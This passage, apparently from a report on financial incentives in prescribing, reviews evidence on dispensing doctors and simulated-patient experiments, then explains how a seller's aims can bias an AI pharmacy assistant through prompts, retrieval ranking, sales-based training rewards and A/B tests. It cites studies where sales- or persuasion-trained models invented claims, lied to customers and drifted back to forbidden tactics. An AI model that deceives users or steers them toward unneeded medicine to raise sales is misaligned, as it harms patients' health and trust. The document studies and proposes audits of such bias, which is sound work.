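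In most older research, dispensing doctors prescribed more. Lim, Emery and Lewis (2009) reviewed 21 papers in *A systematic review … comparing the practices of dispensing and non-dispensing doctors* and concluded that dispensing doctors prescribed more items and fewer generics, but found only limited evidence that they prescribed less judiciously. Goldacre and colleagues point out that many of the studies were small or came from health systems that have since changed. In one older study of 57 doctors in Zimbabwe, those who dispensed gave more drugs, injections and antibiotics per patient but used generics just as often.

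Australia is the clearest exception. *Australian dispensing doctors' prescribing* (Lim, Emery and colleagues, 2011) found that dispensing doctors issued fewer prescriptions per 1,000 patients than other doctors, and Global Family Doctor quotes its conclusion that there was "no evidence" of overprescribing. In interviews, doctors mentioned their peers' expectations and a wish to avoid paperwork. However, fewer prescriptions need not mean less medicine, because a rule lets patients collect the original supply and all the repeats at once. Dispensing doctors used it 314 times per 1,000 prescriptions, against 67 for other doctors.

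Bodnar and colleagues cite two more studies, one Austrian and one Swiss, in which dispensing reduced drug spending or had no significant effect on it. Burkhard and colleagues argue that the Swiss study can't support conclusions about prescribing behaviour or overall costs.

Nearly all of these studies measure how much medicine patients received, but not whether they needed it. The theory predicts that the extra prescriptions go mainly to patients for whom prescribing and not prescribing are about equally reasonable. Stacherl and Renner (2023) make a similar argument about antibiotics, where the right decision is often uncertain and the immediate harm to the patient is small. Insurance and prescribing records rarely contain enough about a patient's condition to test this prediction.

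### The same medicine in smaller packs

A seller can also earn more without changing the drug or the amount a patient takes. English practices receive a fee of a little over £2 each time they dispense an item, whatever its size. Bodnar and colleagues found that dispensing practices issued 19% more prescriptions per patient, but each was for about 17% less medicine.

In *Dispensing practices issue shorter prescription lengths compared with non-dispensing practices*, Holdroyd, Loftus and colleagues (2026) checked this with newer data, 11 million prescriptions from 2023 and 2024. They chose seven drugs with a single standard dose so they could calculate how many days a prescription lasts from the number of tablets. For all seven drugs, dispensing practices issued shorter prescriptions than other practices, by 18% to 26%. Dispensing practices that could sell to a larger share of their patients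 issued even shorter prescriptions.

A practice that gives a patient 28 days' supply at a time instead of 56 earns about 13 fees a year for each drug instead of 6.5, or roughly £14 more. The patient takes the same medicine but has to collect it twice as often. This may do some harm, because a review cited by Holdroyd and colleagues found moderately strong evidence that people take their medicine more reliably when prescriptions last longer. But many local NHS policies recommend 28 days, so some dispensing practices may simply be following the guidance.

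Swiss doctors responded similarly to a different pricing rule. After the reform in Zurich and Winterthur, they replaced large packs with small ones and chose more profitable brands. Burkhard and colleagues cite an earlier study of three active ingredients in which dispensing doctors' preference for small packs raised the price per dose by 3–5%.

Dispensing doctors' use of small packs may be the best evidence that money influences prescribing, because it is hard to think of a medical reason why their patients would need them. An audit of a seller's AI assistant would miss this kind of influence if it checked only whether the assistant recommended the right drug, so it would also need to check pack sizes, refill intervals and subscriptions.

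### A margin cut that led to more treatment

If margins lead doctors to prescribe more, cutting a margin should lead them to prescribe less. In the best-known American case, the opposite happened.

American cancer doctors buy many chemotherapy drugs themselves, give them in their offices and bill Medicare. In January 2005 Medicare cut its payment to the average sales price plus 6%. *How Medicare's Payment Cuts For Cancer Chemotherapy Drugs Changed Patterns Of Treatment* (Jacobson, Earle and colleagues, 2010) examined what happened to patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer, who numbered 222,478 according to I.M. Matters' *Medicare cuts raised chemotherapy treatments, changed drug choices* (2010). The share who received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis rose from 16.5% before the cut to 18.9% afterwards, and almost all of the increase took place in doctors' offices.

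As expected, prescribing shifted toward the drug that earned doctors more. American Medical News (2010) reports that Medicare's payment for a monthly dose of paclitaxel fell from $2,272 to $225, while its payment for docetaxel fell only from $2,732 to $2,506. After the cuts, a doctor who bought at the average price would earn about $13 on paclitaxel and $142 on docetaxel. Among patients who had chemotherapy, the share on paclitaxel fell by 3.8 percentage points, from 30.0% to 26.2%, while the share on docetaxel rose by only 0.5 points, from 9.2% to 9.7%.

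The theory's simple rule can't explain the rise in treatment if *a*, the weight given to the patient, stays fixed. But a practice that has just lost much of its income may value each remaining dollar more, which would lower *a*. In the earlier example, cutting the margin from $6 to $2 raises the share of patients advised to buy from 65% to 70% if the cut also lowers *a* from 2 to 0.5.

The 2010 study compared patients before and after the cut, so another change around 2005 could explain its results. Jacobson, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Physician Agency and Competition*, made this less likely by showing that treatment changed more in states where margins fell further. They also found that the extra chemotherapy helped patients live longer, so it wasn't overprescribing. Some patients had apparently gone without useful treatment while margins were high.

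An earlier study, *Does reimbursement influence chemotherapy treatment for cancer patients* (Jacobson, O'Malley and Earle, 2006), followed 9,357 Medicare patients whose cancer had spread. Higher payments had no measurable effect on whether doctors gave chemotherapy, but doctors who received them chose more expensive regimens for three of the cancers. This fits the theory's prediction that a margin influences the choice of treatment more easily than the decision to treat.

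Cutting a seller's margin may therefore not reduce its sales. The company could try to make up the lost income by changing its assistant to sell more medicine, although there is no evidence yet that any company has done this.

### Rural practices, different patients and convenience

Dispensing practices also differ from other practices in their location and patients. In Bodnar and colleagues' English data, 71% of dispensing practices were in rural areas, against 10% of the others, and their patients were older and had higher rates of most chronic diseases. The 3.1% difference in cost remained after Bodnar and colleagues controlled for age, deprivation and twelve chronic conditions. They then tried a stricter method, which uses only the differences in dispensing that a practice's rural location predicts. It gave a similar estimate for cost, but too imprecise to rule out zero at the usual standard.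 The differences in pack size and in the price of the medicine remained under this method.

Location is less of a problem in Switzerland, where Lucerne and St. Gallen allow dispensing while Bern and Basel ban it. Doctors who care more about money may still choose to dispense, which is harder to rule out. Burkhard and colleagues think this matters little because the cantons made the rules long ago and doctors have limited control over which rules apply to them.

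Convenience is a stronger rival explanation. Patients who get their medicine at the doctor's office can't lose the prescription or skip the pharmacy. The Swiss and English data count only medicines that patients received, so dispensing doctors would look like heavier prescribers even if they prescribed the same amount. To explain the whole 52% increase among Swiss GPs, other doctors' patients would have to leave about a third of their prescribed medicine uncollected, which seems too much in a country with compulsory insurance. To explain the English 3.1%, they would have to leave only 3% uncollected. Convenience could easily account for the extra quantity in England, but not for the smaller packs or the more expensive products.

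A seller's app that delivers medicine to the door has the same advantage. If its users buy more medicine than people who get advice elsewhere, some of the difference will come from patients who need a drug and would otherwise have gone without it.

If money causes the difference in prescribing, the difference should be larger in practices that can sell to more of their patients. Goldacre and colleagues found this pattern in all four drug classes. For statins, the adjusted odds ratio rose from 1.35 in practices that dispensed to few of their patients to 1.79 in those that dispensed to most. Bodnar and colleagues found the reverse for overall costs, which moved closer to those of non-dispensing practices as the share of patients dispensed to grew. They suggest that a dispensary with few customers has to earn more from each to cover its fixed costs.

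### How large the effect is

A margin probably raises spending on medicines by around 3–7% per patient. The lower end comes from England, and the upper end assumes that English doctors change their prescribing only for patients they can sell to. The estimate from the Swiss reform falls in between. Comparisons between Swiss cantons give 34% to 56%, which is better treated as an upper limit. The Australian result and the result from the stricter English method are both consistent with no effect on total spending.

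The effect on which product a doctor picks is better established but varies widely, from one or two prescriptions per thousand for heartburn drugs in England to 80 per thousand for one class of blood pressure drugs. A few practices chose the expensive product most of the time.

Bodnar and colleagues suggest that the gap between England and Switzerland may reflect differences in monitoring and in how doctors earn the rest of their income. English practices are paid largely by the number of patients on their lists, regardless of what those patients buy, while Swiss GPs earn a fee for every contact. An online pharmacy that gives free advice and earns most of its revenue from products depends even more on sales, so the English figures may underestimate how much a margin would affect its assistant's recommendations.

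## Field experiments that removed the doctor's profit

Prescribing records rarely show why a doctor prescribed an unnecessary drug. The doctor may have wanted the income, the patient may have asked for the drug, or the doctor may have wrongly believed that it would help. In clinics in Bamako, the capital of Mali, 58% of patients without malaria still received a malaria drug, according to VoxEU, and many of these drugs were expensive injections normally kept for life-threatening cases. Doctors often blame pressure from patients, but they have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation.

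The remedy for overprescribing depends on its cause. Training helps a doctor who doesn't know the guidelines, but not one who knows them and needs the money. An AI assistant could likewise recommend too many medicines because its owner profits from them, because users ask for them, or because the model has learned poor medical practice.

### How simulated patients separate the causes

A simulated patient describes the same symptoms to every doctor in the same words. The researchers invented the case, so they know which drugs it calls for. They also control patient demand, since the patient asks for a drug only if the script includes the request.

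Knowledge is harder to control. Researchers can randomly assign doctors to different versions of the script, so that each group knows about the same amount on average, or they can measure knowledge separately. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* gave health workers in rural China written test cases, then a month later sent them unannounced patients with scripted symptoms of diabetes or angina. Ignorance probably doesn't explain why a health worker would get the written case right but treat the same illness wrongly in practice.

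To isolate the effect of profit, researchers vary one sentence, in which the patient says where they will buy the medicine. A doctor who earns a share of the hospital pharmacy's sales gains nothing if the patient buys it elsewhere. Any fall in prescribing is then due to the loss of profit, and the unnecessary prescribing that remains has other causes.

### Patients with colds

In *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) sent pairs of simulated patients with the same flu-like complaint to the same doctors in China. One patient in each pair asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate, while the other only described the symptoms. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the informed patients, whose drug bills were also smaller. They also told the informed patients more about side effects, although those conversations went less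 well.

The uninformed patients had not asked for antibiotics, so patient demand can't explain why they received more of them. Doctors' ignorance is not a good explanation either, because a doctor who thought antibiotics were necessary should have prescribed them despite the informed patient's question. But the evidence that profit was the motive is indirect, because doctors might have guessed that the informed patients didn't want antibiotics.

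Currie, Lin and Meng (2014), in *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, tested the effect of the doctor's profit directly by having some patients say they would buy their drugs at an outside pharmacy. The complaint was again mild, and none of the patients had insurance. Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, calculates from an earlier version of the paper that this statement cut drug spending by 63%, from about 105 yuan to about 39. The statement had a larger effect than a patient's display of knowledge. Currie, Lin and Meng concluded that money was the main cause of antibiotic abuse in China, at least for young, healthy patients like theirs.

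### Crossing profit with insurance

Lu's own experiment took place in Beijing's top-rated hospitals in the summer of 2010, when they still charged the 15% markup. She and an assistant made 196 visits, posing as relatives of a man in another region. Doctors in China often see family members on a patient's behalf, so the testers could present the illness as a list of test results that did not depend on their own appearance or acting.

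The testers used two invented patients. One, presented at 25 hospitals, was a 66-year-old man with newly discovered diabetes, high blood pressure and slightly raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. He needed drugs for the diabetes and high blood pressure, but his triglycerides were too low to treat under medical guidelines. The other, presented at 24 hospitals, was a 65-year-old whose blood pressure was still high despite an expensive branded drug.

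Each hospital department received four visits, one for each combination of whether the patient was insured and whether the doctor could profit. The tester told the registration desk whether the patient had government insurance, and hospitals did not check this. She then told the doctor either that the patient, her relative, had asked her to buy the medicines at the hospital or that he wanted to buy them at his local store. Lu calculated the cost of every prescription from the hospital's prices, so differences in spending reflect only what the doctors prescribed.

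| Patient's insurance and place of purchase | Doctors prescribing the unneeded triglyceride drug | Monthly cost of diabetes and blood pressure drugs (yuan) | Branded share of those drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, buying at the hospital | 64% | 425 | 83% |
| Uninsured, buying at the hospital | 40% | 299 | 68% |
| Insured, buying elsewhere | 28% | 325 | 81% |
| Uninsured, buying elsewhere | 40% | 307 | 80% |

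For insured patients, the prospect of a sale more than doubled the share of doctors who prescribed the unneeded drug. It also added about 100 yuan a month to the cost of treating the other conditions. For uninsured patients, it had almost no effect on either the prescribing or the cost.

When doctors earned nothing from the sale, the extra spending on insured patients shrank to about 17 yuan, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply choosing expensive drugs because they thought them slightly better and sparing uninsured patients the cost, since they would then have done the same without a profit. Lu attributes 80% of the extra spending on insured patients to the doctors' financial interest. That figure is uncertain, because her data are also compatible with a gap of up to about 60 yuan among doctors who had nothing to gain.

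Lu suggests that doctors who stood to profit kept uninsured patients' bills down because a large bill might lose them the sale. Insurance removes most of that risk. If it covered 85% of the cost, as she assumes, an insured patient with a 43% larger bill would still pay less than a quarter of what an uninsured one paid. Fear of losing the sale would also explain the low share of branded drugs in the second row, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. Uninsured patients may have got more generics from doctors who hoped to sell to them than from doctors who had no stake in the sale.

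Doctors also overprescribed for reasons other than profit. About a third of those who expected to earn nothing still prescribed the triglyceride drug. They may have misjudged the guidelines, followed a habit, or wanted to satisfy a relative who had mentioned the triglycerides as a problem. The triglyceride figures come from only 25 visits per row, so 64% is 16 doctors and 28% is seven. The difference between 64% and 28% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 64% and 40% is borderline.

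Among uninsured patients, spending fell by 63% in the buy-elsewhere experiment on mild colds and hardly changed in Lu's. Lu points out that most of the drugs for a mild cold are unnecessary, so a doctor can leave out nearly all of them, whereas the patients in her experiment needed most of theirs. The bill for a cold was also much smaller, which may have made doctors less afraid of losing the sale. The third difference is a more serious problem for the method, because the patients with colds made it clear that they were buying elsewhere for the price, and some doctors may have prescribed less out of consideration for them.

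### What else the doctor may infer

Patients who say they plan to buy elsewhere may seem poorer, more careful with money or less trusting, so the statement may change more than the doctor's profit. Lu asked several doctors about this beforehand, and they said that patients from other regions had many reasons to buy at home, few of them related to income. For example, some insurers won't reimburse drugs bought in another region. Her results also count against this objection. If doctors were responding to signs of thrift, spending should have fallen for uninsured patients too, but it did not.

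She considered two other explanations. Doctors might avoid drugs that the patient's local store might not stock, but nearly all the drugs they prescribed for diabetes and blood pressure were on the national list of essential medicines. They might also be more careful when a stranger would read the prescription, but Chinese prescriptions lasted a month at most, so other professionals would soon see the treatment wherever the patient bought it.

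An experiment in South Africa is a better check because the doctors had the opposite incentive. Some South African doctors charge a flat fee that covers the consultation and the medicines, so an expensive drug reduces their profit. Lagarde and Blaauw (2022), in *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard*, sent two simulated patients with viral bronchitis to each of 113 such doctors. One of the two, chosen at random, asked for a prescription to fill elsewhere, so the doctor would not have to pay for the drugs. Doctors prescribed these patients drugs worth 37% more than those they prescribed the other patients.

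The doctors chose fewer generics, more expensive manufacturers and more expensive packaging, but did not switch to stronger or different medicines. If they had mainly taken the request as a sign that the patient was short of money, their prescriptions should have become cheaper, as they did in China. Doctors in both countries seem to have responded to their own financial incentives. However, Lagarde and Blaauw do not rule out that the South African doctors thought the patient wanted better drugs, or expected pharmacies not to stock the cheapest ones.

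The number of unnecessary drugs barely changed. Nearly all the doctors gave some even when they were paying for the drugs themselves, and the request had no effect on the use of antibiotics. Insurance made no measurable difference, although the sample was too small to rule one out. The doctors' finances therefore affected which version of a drug the patient got much more than whether the patient got one. The theory predicts this pattern for close substitutes, but the Beijing doctors also changed whether they prescribed an unneeded drug.

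### Prescribing less under observation

Researchers can test whether doctors know that they are overprescribing without changing the doctors' income. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* (Cheo, Ge and colleagues, 2020) studied 96 private clinics in the Chinese city of Jinan in late 2015. Each had a single doctor, who usually charged nothing for a consultation and earned a living mainly from drug sales. Students posed as patients, using a script similar to the one in the earlier antibiotic experiments. They reported tiredness, slight dizziness, a sore throat, a poor appetite and a temperature of 37°C that morning, and never used the word "cold".

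After a first round of visits, the researchers warned half of the clinics that a mystery shopper would come. Three weeks later, doctors in those clinics were less likely to prescribe, though the reduction was mostly in drugs other than antibiotics. The warning contained no medical information, so at least some of these doctors probably already knew that the drugs were unnecessary, although they did have time to look up the guidelines. The clinics' business model is similar to that of a pharmacy app that gives free advice.

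The reforms that banned markups in China's public hospitals largely did not cover such private clinics. Repeating Lu's experiment in the public hospitals would be a good test of the ban, because a patient's plan to buy medicine elsewhere should no longer affect what a doctor prescribes. Later Chinese studies with simulated patients have tended to measure the quality of care instead. *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, for example, sent five trained women with a scripted asthma case to rural health workers in December 2017.

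Online consultations are closer to the setting of a seller-owned adviser. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, Song, Gong and colleagues (2024) had ten simulated patients consult doctors on public and private Chinese platforms about hives or a child's diarrhoea, in 594 interactions. Comparing public and private platforms can reveal differences in care, but the platforms may also differ in their doctors, fees and users. To find out whether profit was responsible, researchers would need to change where patients buy the medicine while keeping the platform the same.

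### Patients and places outside the experiments

All of these experiments used cases where an unneeded drug was unlikely to do immediate harm. A doctor who sells cold remedies too freely may still send a patient with chest pain to hospital, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous triage errors. The patients were also new to the doctors. A doctor might treat a regular patient more carefully, or might prescribe an unnecessary drug to keep a patient who would otherwise not return. That second motive is financial, and it remains even when the patient says they will buy the drug elsewhere.

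The experiments that changed where patients bought their drugs come from only two countries, and the strongest evidence that profit influences prescribing comes from China, where hospitals relied unusually heavily on drug sales. Lu's sample covers only top-rated hospitals in one city. She also had to exclude hospitals that issued prescriptions only to patients who bought the drugs there. Doctors at the excluded hospitals might well have responded more strongly to profit than the ones she studied.

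Doctors can't consent to a particular visit in advance without spoiling it, so the method relies on deceiving them. Cheo and colleagues argue that the deception is acceptable if researchers protect the doctors' confidentiality, the risks are minimal and the results are likely to be useful. The visits also take up time that real patients could have used. The simulated patients face some risk too, so those in the asthma study learned set phrases for refusing invasive procedures. Lu avoided this risk by having the patient stay at home.

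### The same test for an AI assistant

Researchers already test AI chatbots with simulated patients, and they could easily have some of those patients say they will buy their medicine elsewhere. Two simulated patients would describe the same month of heartburn in the same words. One would then say they will order whatever they need in the app, and the other that they will buy it at a pharmacy near work. Both should get the same medical advice, including whether to take a medicine, which one, and how much to buy, though a link to the shop might reasonably appear in only one of the answers.

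The test would be easier to run on an assistant than on doctors. Lu could not present the same numbers to one doctor four times without arousing suspicion, so she mostly had to compare different doctors. An assistant that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can receive the same case thousands of times. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,600 conversations for each version, a number that is practical only with software. If human doctors on the platform review the answers, the objections about deception and wasted time still apply.

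An assistant might also infer from the sentence that the user is short of money. A third version could test this by having the user ask to keep costs down but still buy in the app. If that produced the same change as buying elsewhere, the user's apparent need to save money would be the more likely explanation.

Finding no difference would be harder to interpret for an assistant than for a doctor. Doctors know they earn nothing when the patient buys elsewhere, and can adjust their prescribing. An assistant rewarded for sales in training may have learned to recommend tablets freely to everyone, including users who say they will buy from a competitor. And if it can look up only its owner's catalogue, it may name the same products in both versions of the experiment. Researchers would have to compare the assistant with one that has no connection to the seller to detect this bias.

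## How a seller's aims can enter an AI assistant

An assistant earns nothing from a sale, so its owner's interest can affect the advice only through the way people build and run it. The owner can write that interest into the instructions. It can also enter through the catalogue, the training, the sales tests used to choose which version stays online, the threshold for suggesting treatment, the page layout and the product descriptions that outside sellers supply. Most of these routes can bias the advice without anyone intending it, because raising sales is part of people's ordinary work in a shop.

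Medicine sellers publish little about how they build their assistants, so most of the evidence comes from general shopping sites and laboratory experiments.

### Instructions in the system prompt

The most direct route is a sentence in the system prompt, such as "recommend our own-brand heartburn tablet first". It takes a minute to write and applies to every later conversation. Many models comply. Jiang, Li and colleagues found in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) that one sentence stating a sales objective raised the share of replies pushing the company's option from 13.9% to 54.1% across nine open models. GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the company's option.

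A prompt can also favour sales without an instruction to sell. The supplement shop's prompt described earlier only listed the commissions. A pharmacy might instruct its assistant to end every answer with a next step that the user can take in the app. Most of the available steps would be purchases, even though the instruction sounds like good customer service.

Outsiders normally can't see the prompt, but it is a short text in plain language, so a regulator who obtained it could read it and show it to a court. An operator that wanted to avoid leaving such evidence would do better to use another route.

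### Retrieval, and what a medical search system optimises

Retrieval limits an assistant to its owner's stock and also sets the order in which the model reads the products. If the ranking formula gives even a little weight to profit margin, the most profitable of several equivalent tablets will come first, and the model may well name the first one it reads. A shop can leave out rival products without any bad intent, since it has little reason to load products it doesn't sell. But someone has to decide to rank by margin, though they may think of it as ordinary merchandising.

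*AR-Med* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a medical search system running on an online platform that delivers medicines. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. When a user types a query, the system gathers background information on it from the web, discards what is irrelevant, and identifies details such as the brand, dosage form and intended effect. It extracts similar details from each product's name and photographs. A language model then judges how well the product matches the query. Because large models are too slow for live searches, the engineers trained a much smaller one to imitate a large one.

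To measure accuracy, 20 medical experts labelled 4,400 pairs of queries and products. A product is highly relevant if its brand, dosage form and other key attributes match the query, less relevant if the brand or form differs but the use overlaps, and irrelevant if its use is completely different. The platform's old system matched the experts' labels on 69% of pairs and the new one on over 93%. These rules don't include price or margin, and better matching protects patients from buying the wrong drug.

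The system judges whether a product fits a search, not whether the person needs one. Wang and colleagues discuss the query "wind-cold common cold", which could mean the illness or a remedy called Wind-cold Granules. They ask whether those granules or a capsule containing paracetamol and amantadine should come first. The system ranks only products, so it can't suggest resting for a few days. That is reasonable for a shop's search box, but an assistant that relied on the same search to decide what to suggest would start by assuming that the user should buy something.

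The engineers also tested the system on a quarter of live traffic for 14 days. They reported clicks, conversion and orders, which rose by 0.29% in the platform's medical channel and 0.35% in its main medical search. They did not report whether buyers received a suitable medicine or recovered, so orders could have risen because more people found the medicine they needed or because more people bought one they didn't need.

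Outsiders can detect a narrow catalogue by comparing an assistant's suggestions with what other pharmacies sell. Ranking products by profit margin is much harder to detect, because outsiders would need to know what the seller pays its suppliers.

### Training on sales

Purchases are a tempting way to score an assistant during training because they are immediate and free to collect, whereas a patient's recovery may take weeks and usually goes unrecorded. Shopping sites already train on customer behaviour. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Its engineers retrain it every day on users' clicks. In a thirty-day test, the system raised the orders credited to its suggestions by 10.31%.

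El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what such training does to honesty. They had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, each write two sales pitches for every product in a set of electronics listed on Amazon. Twenty customers, played by another AI model, chose between the two pitches, and El and Zou trained the model on the winners. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products and had another AI model check every pitch against the product's description.

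El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. When El and Zou checked the untrained model's pitches three times, the results ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a rise of that size could be noise.

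El and Zou's paper gives better evidence from repeating the experiment with a second simulated audience. Misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The clearest rise was from 2.44% to 3.58%. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product's description didn't mention the material. The training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

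No one seems to have repeated this experiment exactly, but two later studies come close, with conflicting results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials and rewarded them only for making an AI juror more confident of guilt. With a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when they played a nutritionist advising a patient, a role they had not trained for. Honest logical arguments persuaded the juror too, but the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest persuasion. The models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than deliberate lies.

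*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear effect from training a customer-service model on conversations that had ended the way the company preferred, for example with a customer not getting a refund they were owed. The model lied in 51% of test conversations before the training and 52% afterwards. But only about 10% of the practice conversations had ended in the company's favour, so the model had few examples to learn from, and the training was brief.

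Training on sales or persuasion can therefore make a model less honest, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments. All three studies looked mainly for false or manipulative statements. A health adviser could sell more medicine by suggesting it more often, without saying anything false, and none of these experiments measured that.

### How the reward changes the answer to a mild cold

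Suppose a pharmacy trains its assistant on patients' ratings, from 1 to 5, and adds a bonus of *w* points when the patient buys something:

reward = rating + *w* × purchase,

where purchase is 1 if the patient buys and 0 otherwise. A patient with a mild cold could get one of three answers. The ratings and purchase rates here are invented.

| Answer | Average rating | Share who buy | Reward, *w* = 0 | Reward, *w* = 1 | Reward, *w* = 2 |
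|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, and see a doctor if it gets worse | 4.2 | 5% | **4.20** | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| Rest, with a cold remedy if you want relief | 4.1 | 30% | 4.10 | **4.40** | 4.70 |
| Start this cold remedy today, and rest | 3.9 | 45% | 3.90 | 4.35 | **4.80** |

With no bonus, the advice to rest has the highest reward, so training favours it. When *w* is above 0.4, offering the remedy as an option has the highest reward, and above about 1.33 the assistant learns to tell patients to start the remedy today. All three answers are medically defensible, and nobody has told the assistant to recommend medicines. The team might not think of the bonus as a sales target if a purchase appears on its dashboard as a "successful session".

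Ratings give less protection than they seem to, because patients rarely notice that a remedy was unnecessary. If patients liked to leave with something and rated the optional remedy 4.3, it would score highest even without a purchase bonus. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on user feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation. Rewarding return visits has a different problem, because patients who recover may have no reason to come back.

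Outsiders can almost never see directly whether a seller's aims have entered an assistant through the reward used to train it. There is no instruction to find, and the company's own staff may not know that the reward changed the advice. A regulator could ask how the company calculates the reward, but everyone else has to infer its influence from the assistant's answers.

### Keeping whichever version sells more

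In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page or an assistant to different users and keeps the one that does better. *SimGym* (2026) calls this the "gold standard" for evaluating changes to online shops, where the better version is usually the one that sells more. Twenty successive changes that each raise purchases by 1% together raise them by 22%. Without altering the model, one change might shorten a warning and another might move the sentence "this usually clears up by itself" below the product.

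*SHE* (2025) describes a similar case at Taobao. Engineers built a search system whose results human assessors judged more relevant, but orders and sales value fell slightly when it went online. The engineers found that an earlier stage of the search supplied many products that were relevant but had sold poorly in the past. They fixed this partly by adding a stage that ranked products by both relevance and likelihood of purchase. Sales recovered, and orders rose by 1.26% in a four-day test.

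The engineers treated the loss of sales as a fault to correct, even though the results had become more relevant. Nothing suggests that they wanted worse results, and shoppers may well prefer products that sell well. In a pharmacy, however, a relevant product that sells poorly might be a cheap generic.

A seller's aims can also enter through the other measures used to judge an assistant. *E-GenRM* (2026) reports a 14-day test of a Taobao shopping assistant in which user satisfaction rose by 2.33 percentage points and product-card coverage, presumably the share of answers that display a product, rose by 7.47. It counts both as improvements. Showing more products makes sense in a shopping assistant, but a health assistant judged the same way would score better for showing a product to someone who only needed rest.

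An outsider with several accounts might notice that different users see different versions. Only the company's own records would show what it measured and which versions it rejected. Those records could show, for example, that the company had dropped a version that patients rated higher than the one it kept.

### A lower threshold for treatment

An assistant also has to decide when a complaint deserves treatment. If its threshold is slightly lower, the only additional patients it recommends treatment to are those for whom the choice is close, as in the earlier model of an adviser who earns a margin, so each extra suggestion is easy to defend.

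A product manager could deliberately lower an assistant's threshold for recommending medicine, but the threshold could also fall as a side effect of training on purchase data or testing which version leads to more sales. A cautious developer might even lower it to avoid missing patients who need treatment. There is no published evidence that a medicine seller has lowered it to increase sales. The threshold seems adjustable, since *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) used further training to make models recommend medication more accurately without overprescribing. Similar training with different examples could presumably make a model overprescribe.

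To detect a lowered threshold, outsiders would need many borderline cases, with independent clinicians or an unaffiliated assistant for comparison.

### Buy buttons and checkout suggestions

A "buy now" button beside a tablet's name makes buying easier than waiting. The shop can also keep suggesting products after the patient has decided what to buy. *OxygenREC* (2025) describes a recommendation system for online shopping that makes suggestions during checkout to "drive immediate additional conversions". A patient paying for heartburn tablets might see a probiotic at checkout that the assistant never mentioned.

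Most such designs are ordinary retail practice, and a delivery button helps someone who is ill at home. But some are manipulative. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of about 11,000 shopping websites that found "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own interests, on 11% of them. This route is the easiest to observe because anyone can take a screenshot.

### Descriptions written by sellers

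Many platforms carry products from outside merchants, who write their own descriptions. An assistant that reads those descriptions can repeat their exaggerations even if the platform is honest. Wang and colleagues report that merchants on the medicine platform put words from popular brands into product names to attract searches. One product's name imitated that of a well-known digestive remedy from the brand Tongrentang. Their system compares product names with photographs of the packaging to catch this, so in this case the platform is protecting its users from the merchants.

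AI can make the problem worse by writing the descriptions. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up a market of ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon. In each round, AI sellers rewrote their tools' descriptions solely to be chosen more often, and AI buyers picked tools based on those descriptions. Sellers running on all five models tested added claims that their tools could not reliably fulfil. Buyers still found tools that worked with four of the models, but with the fifth, the sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable, and the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate for random choice.

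Those buyers increasingly chose whichever tool came first in the list. If an assistant chose among similar-looking medicines the same way, whoever set the order would determine which one sold. Unlike data tools, licensed drugs have labels approved by regulators, so the risk is probably greater for supplements. Outsiders can compare a description with the packaging or with published evidence, but they can't easily tell how much the description influenced the assistant's answer.

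### Using the same controls for the patient

An operator can use nearly all of these controls to protect patients instead. It can instruct the assistant to say when no medicine is needed and to name the cheapest equivalent, even if the shop doesn't stock it. It can let the search return "no product". It can also change the reward. Suppose, in the cold example, that pharmacists review the answers and deduct one point for each unnecessary remedy. If they judge that this patient needs none, the advice to rest again scores highest even at *w* = 2, with 4.30 against 3.70 and 3.80.

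Experiments suggest such changes can work. When Wei and colleagues deducted points for dishonest or coercive tactics, their models used fewer than half as many. Training the customer-service model on conversations in which customers got what they were owed cut its lying from 51% to 40%. The Taobao shopping assistant learned from judgments of how good its answers were, with no reward for purchases.

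A company can also apply a good policy much more consistently than independent doctors can. It can test a revised assistant on thousands of cases and then use it in every consultation from the next day.

But the owner has to want this, and training that still rewards sales may undo a good instruction. Wei and colleagues gave their models a list of forbidden tactics, which helped at first. As training for persuasion continued, the models went back to those tactics, even when their written reasoning mentioned the rules. Deducting points for using them worked better, but it left the models much less persuasive than training on persuasion alone. A seller that did the same would probably lose sales. In the example of the cold, changing the advice from "start this remedy today" to "rest" reduces purchases from 45 per hundred consultations to five.

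## How much AI models overprescribe with no instruction to sell

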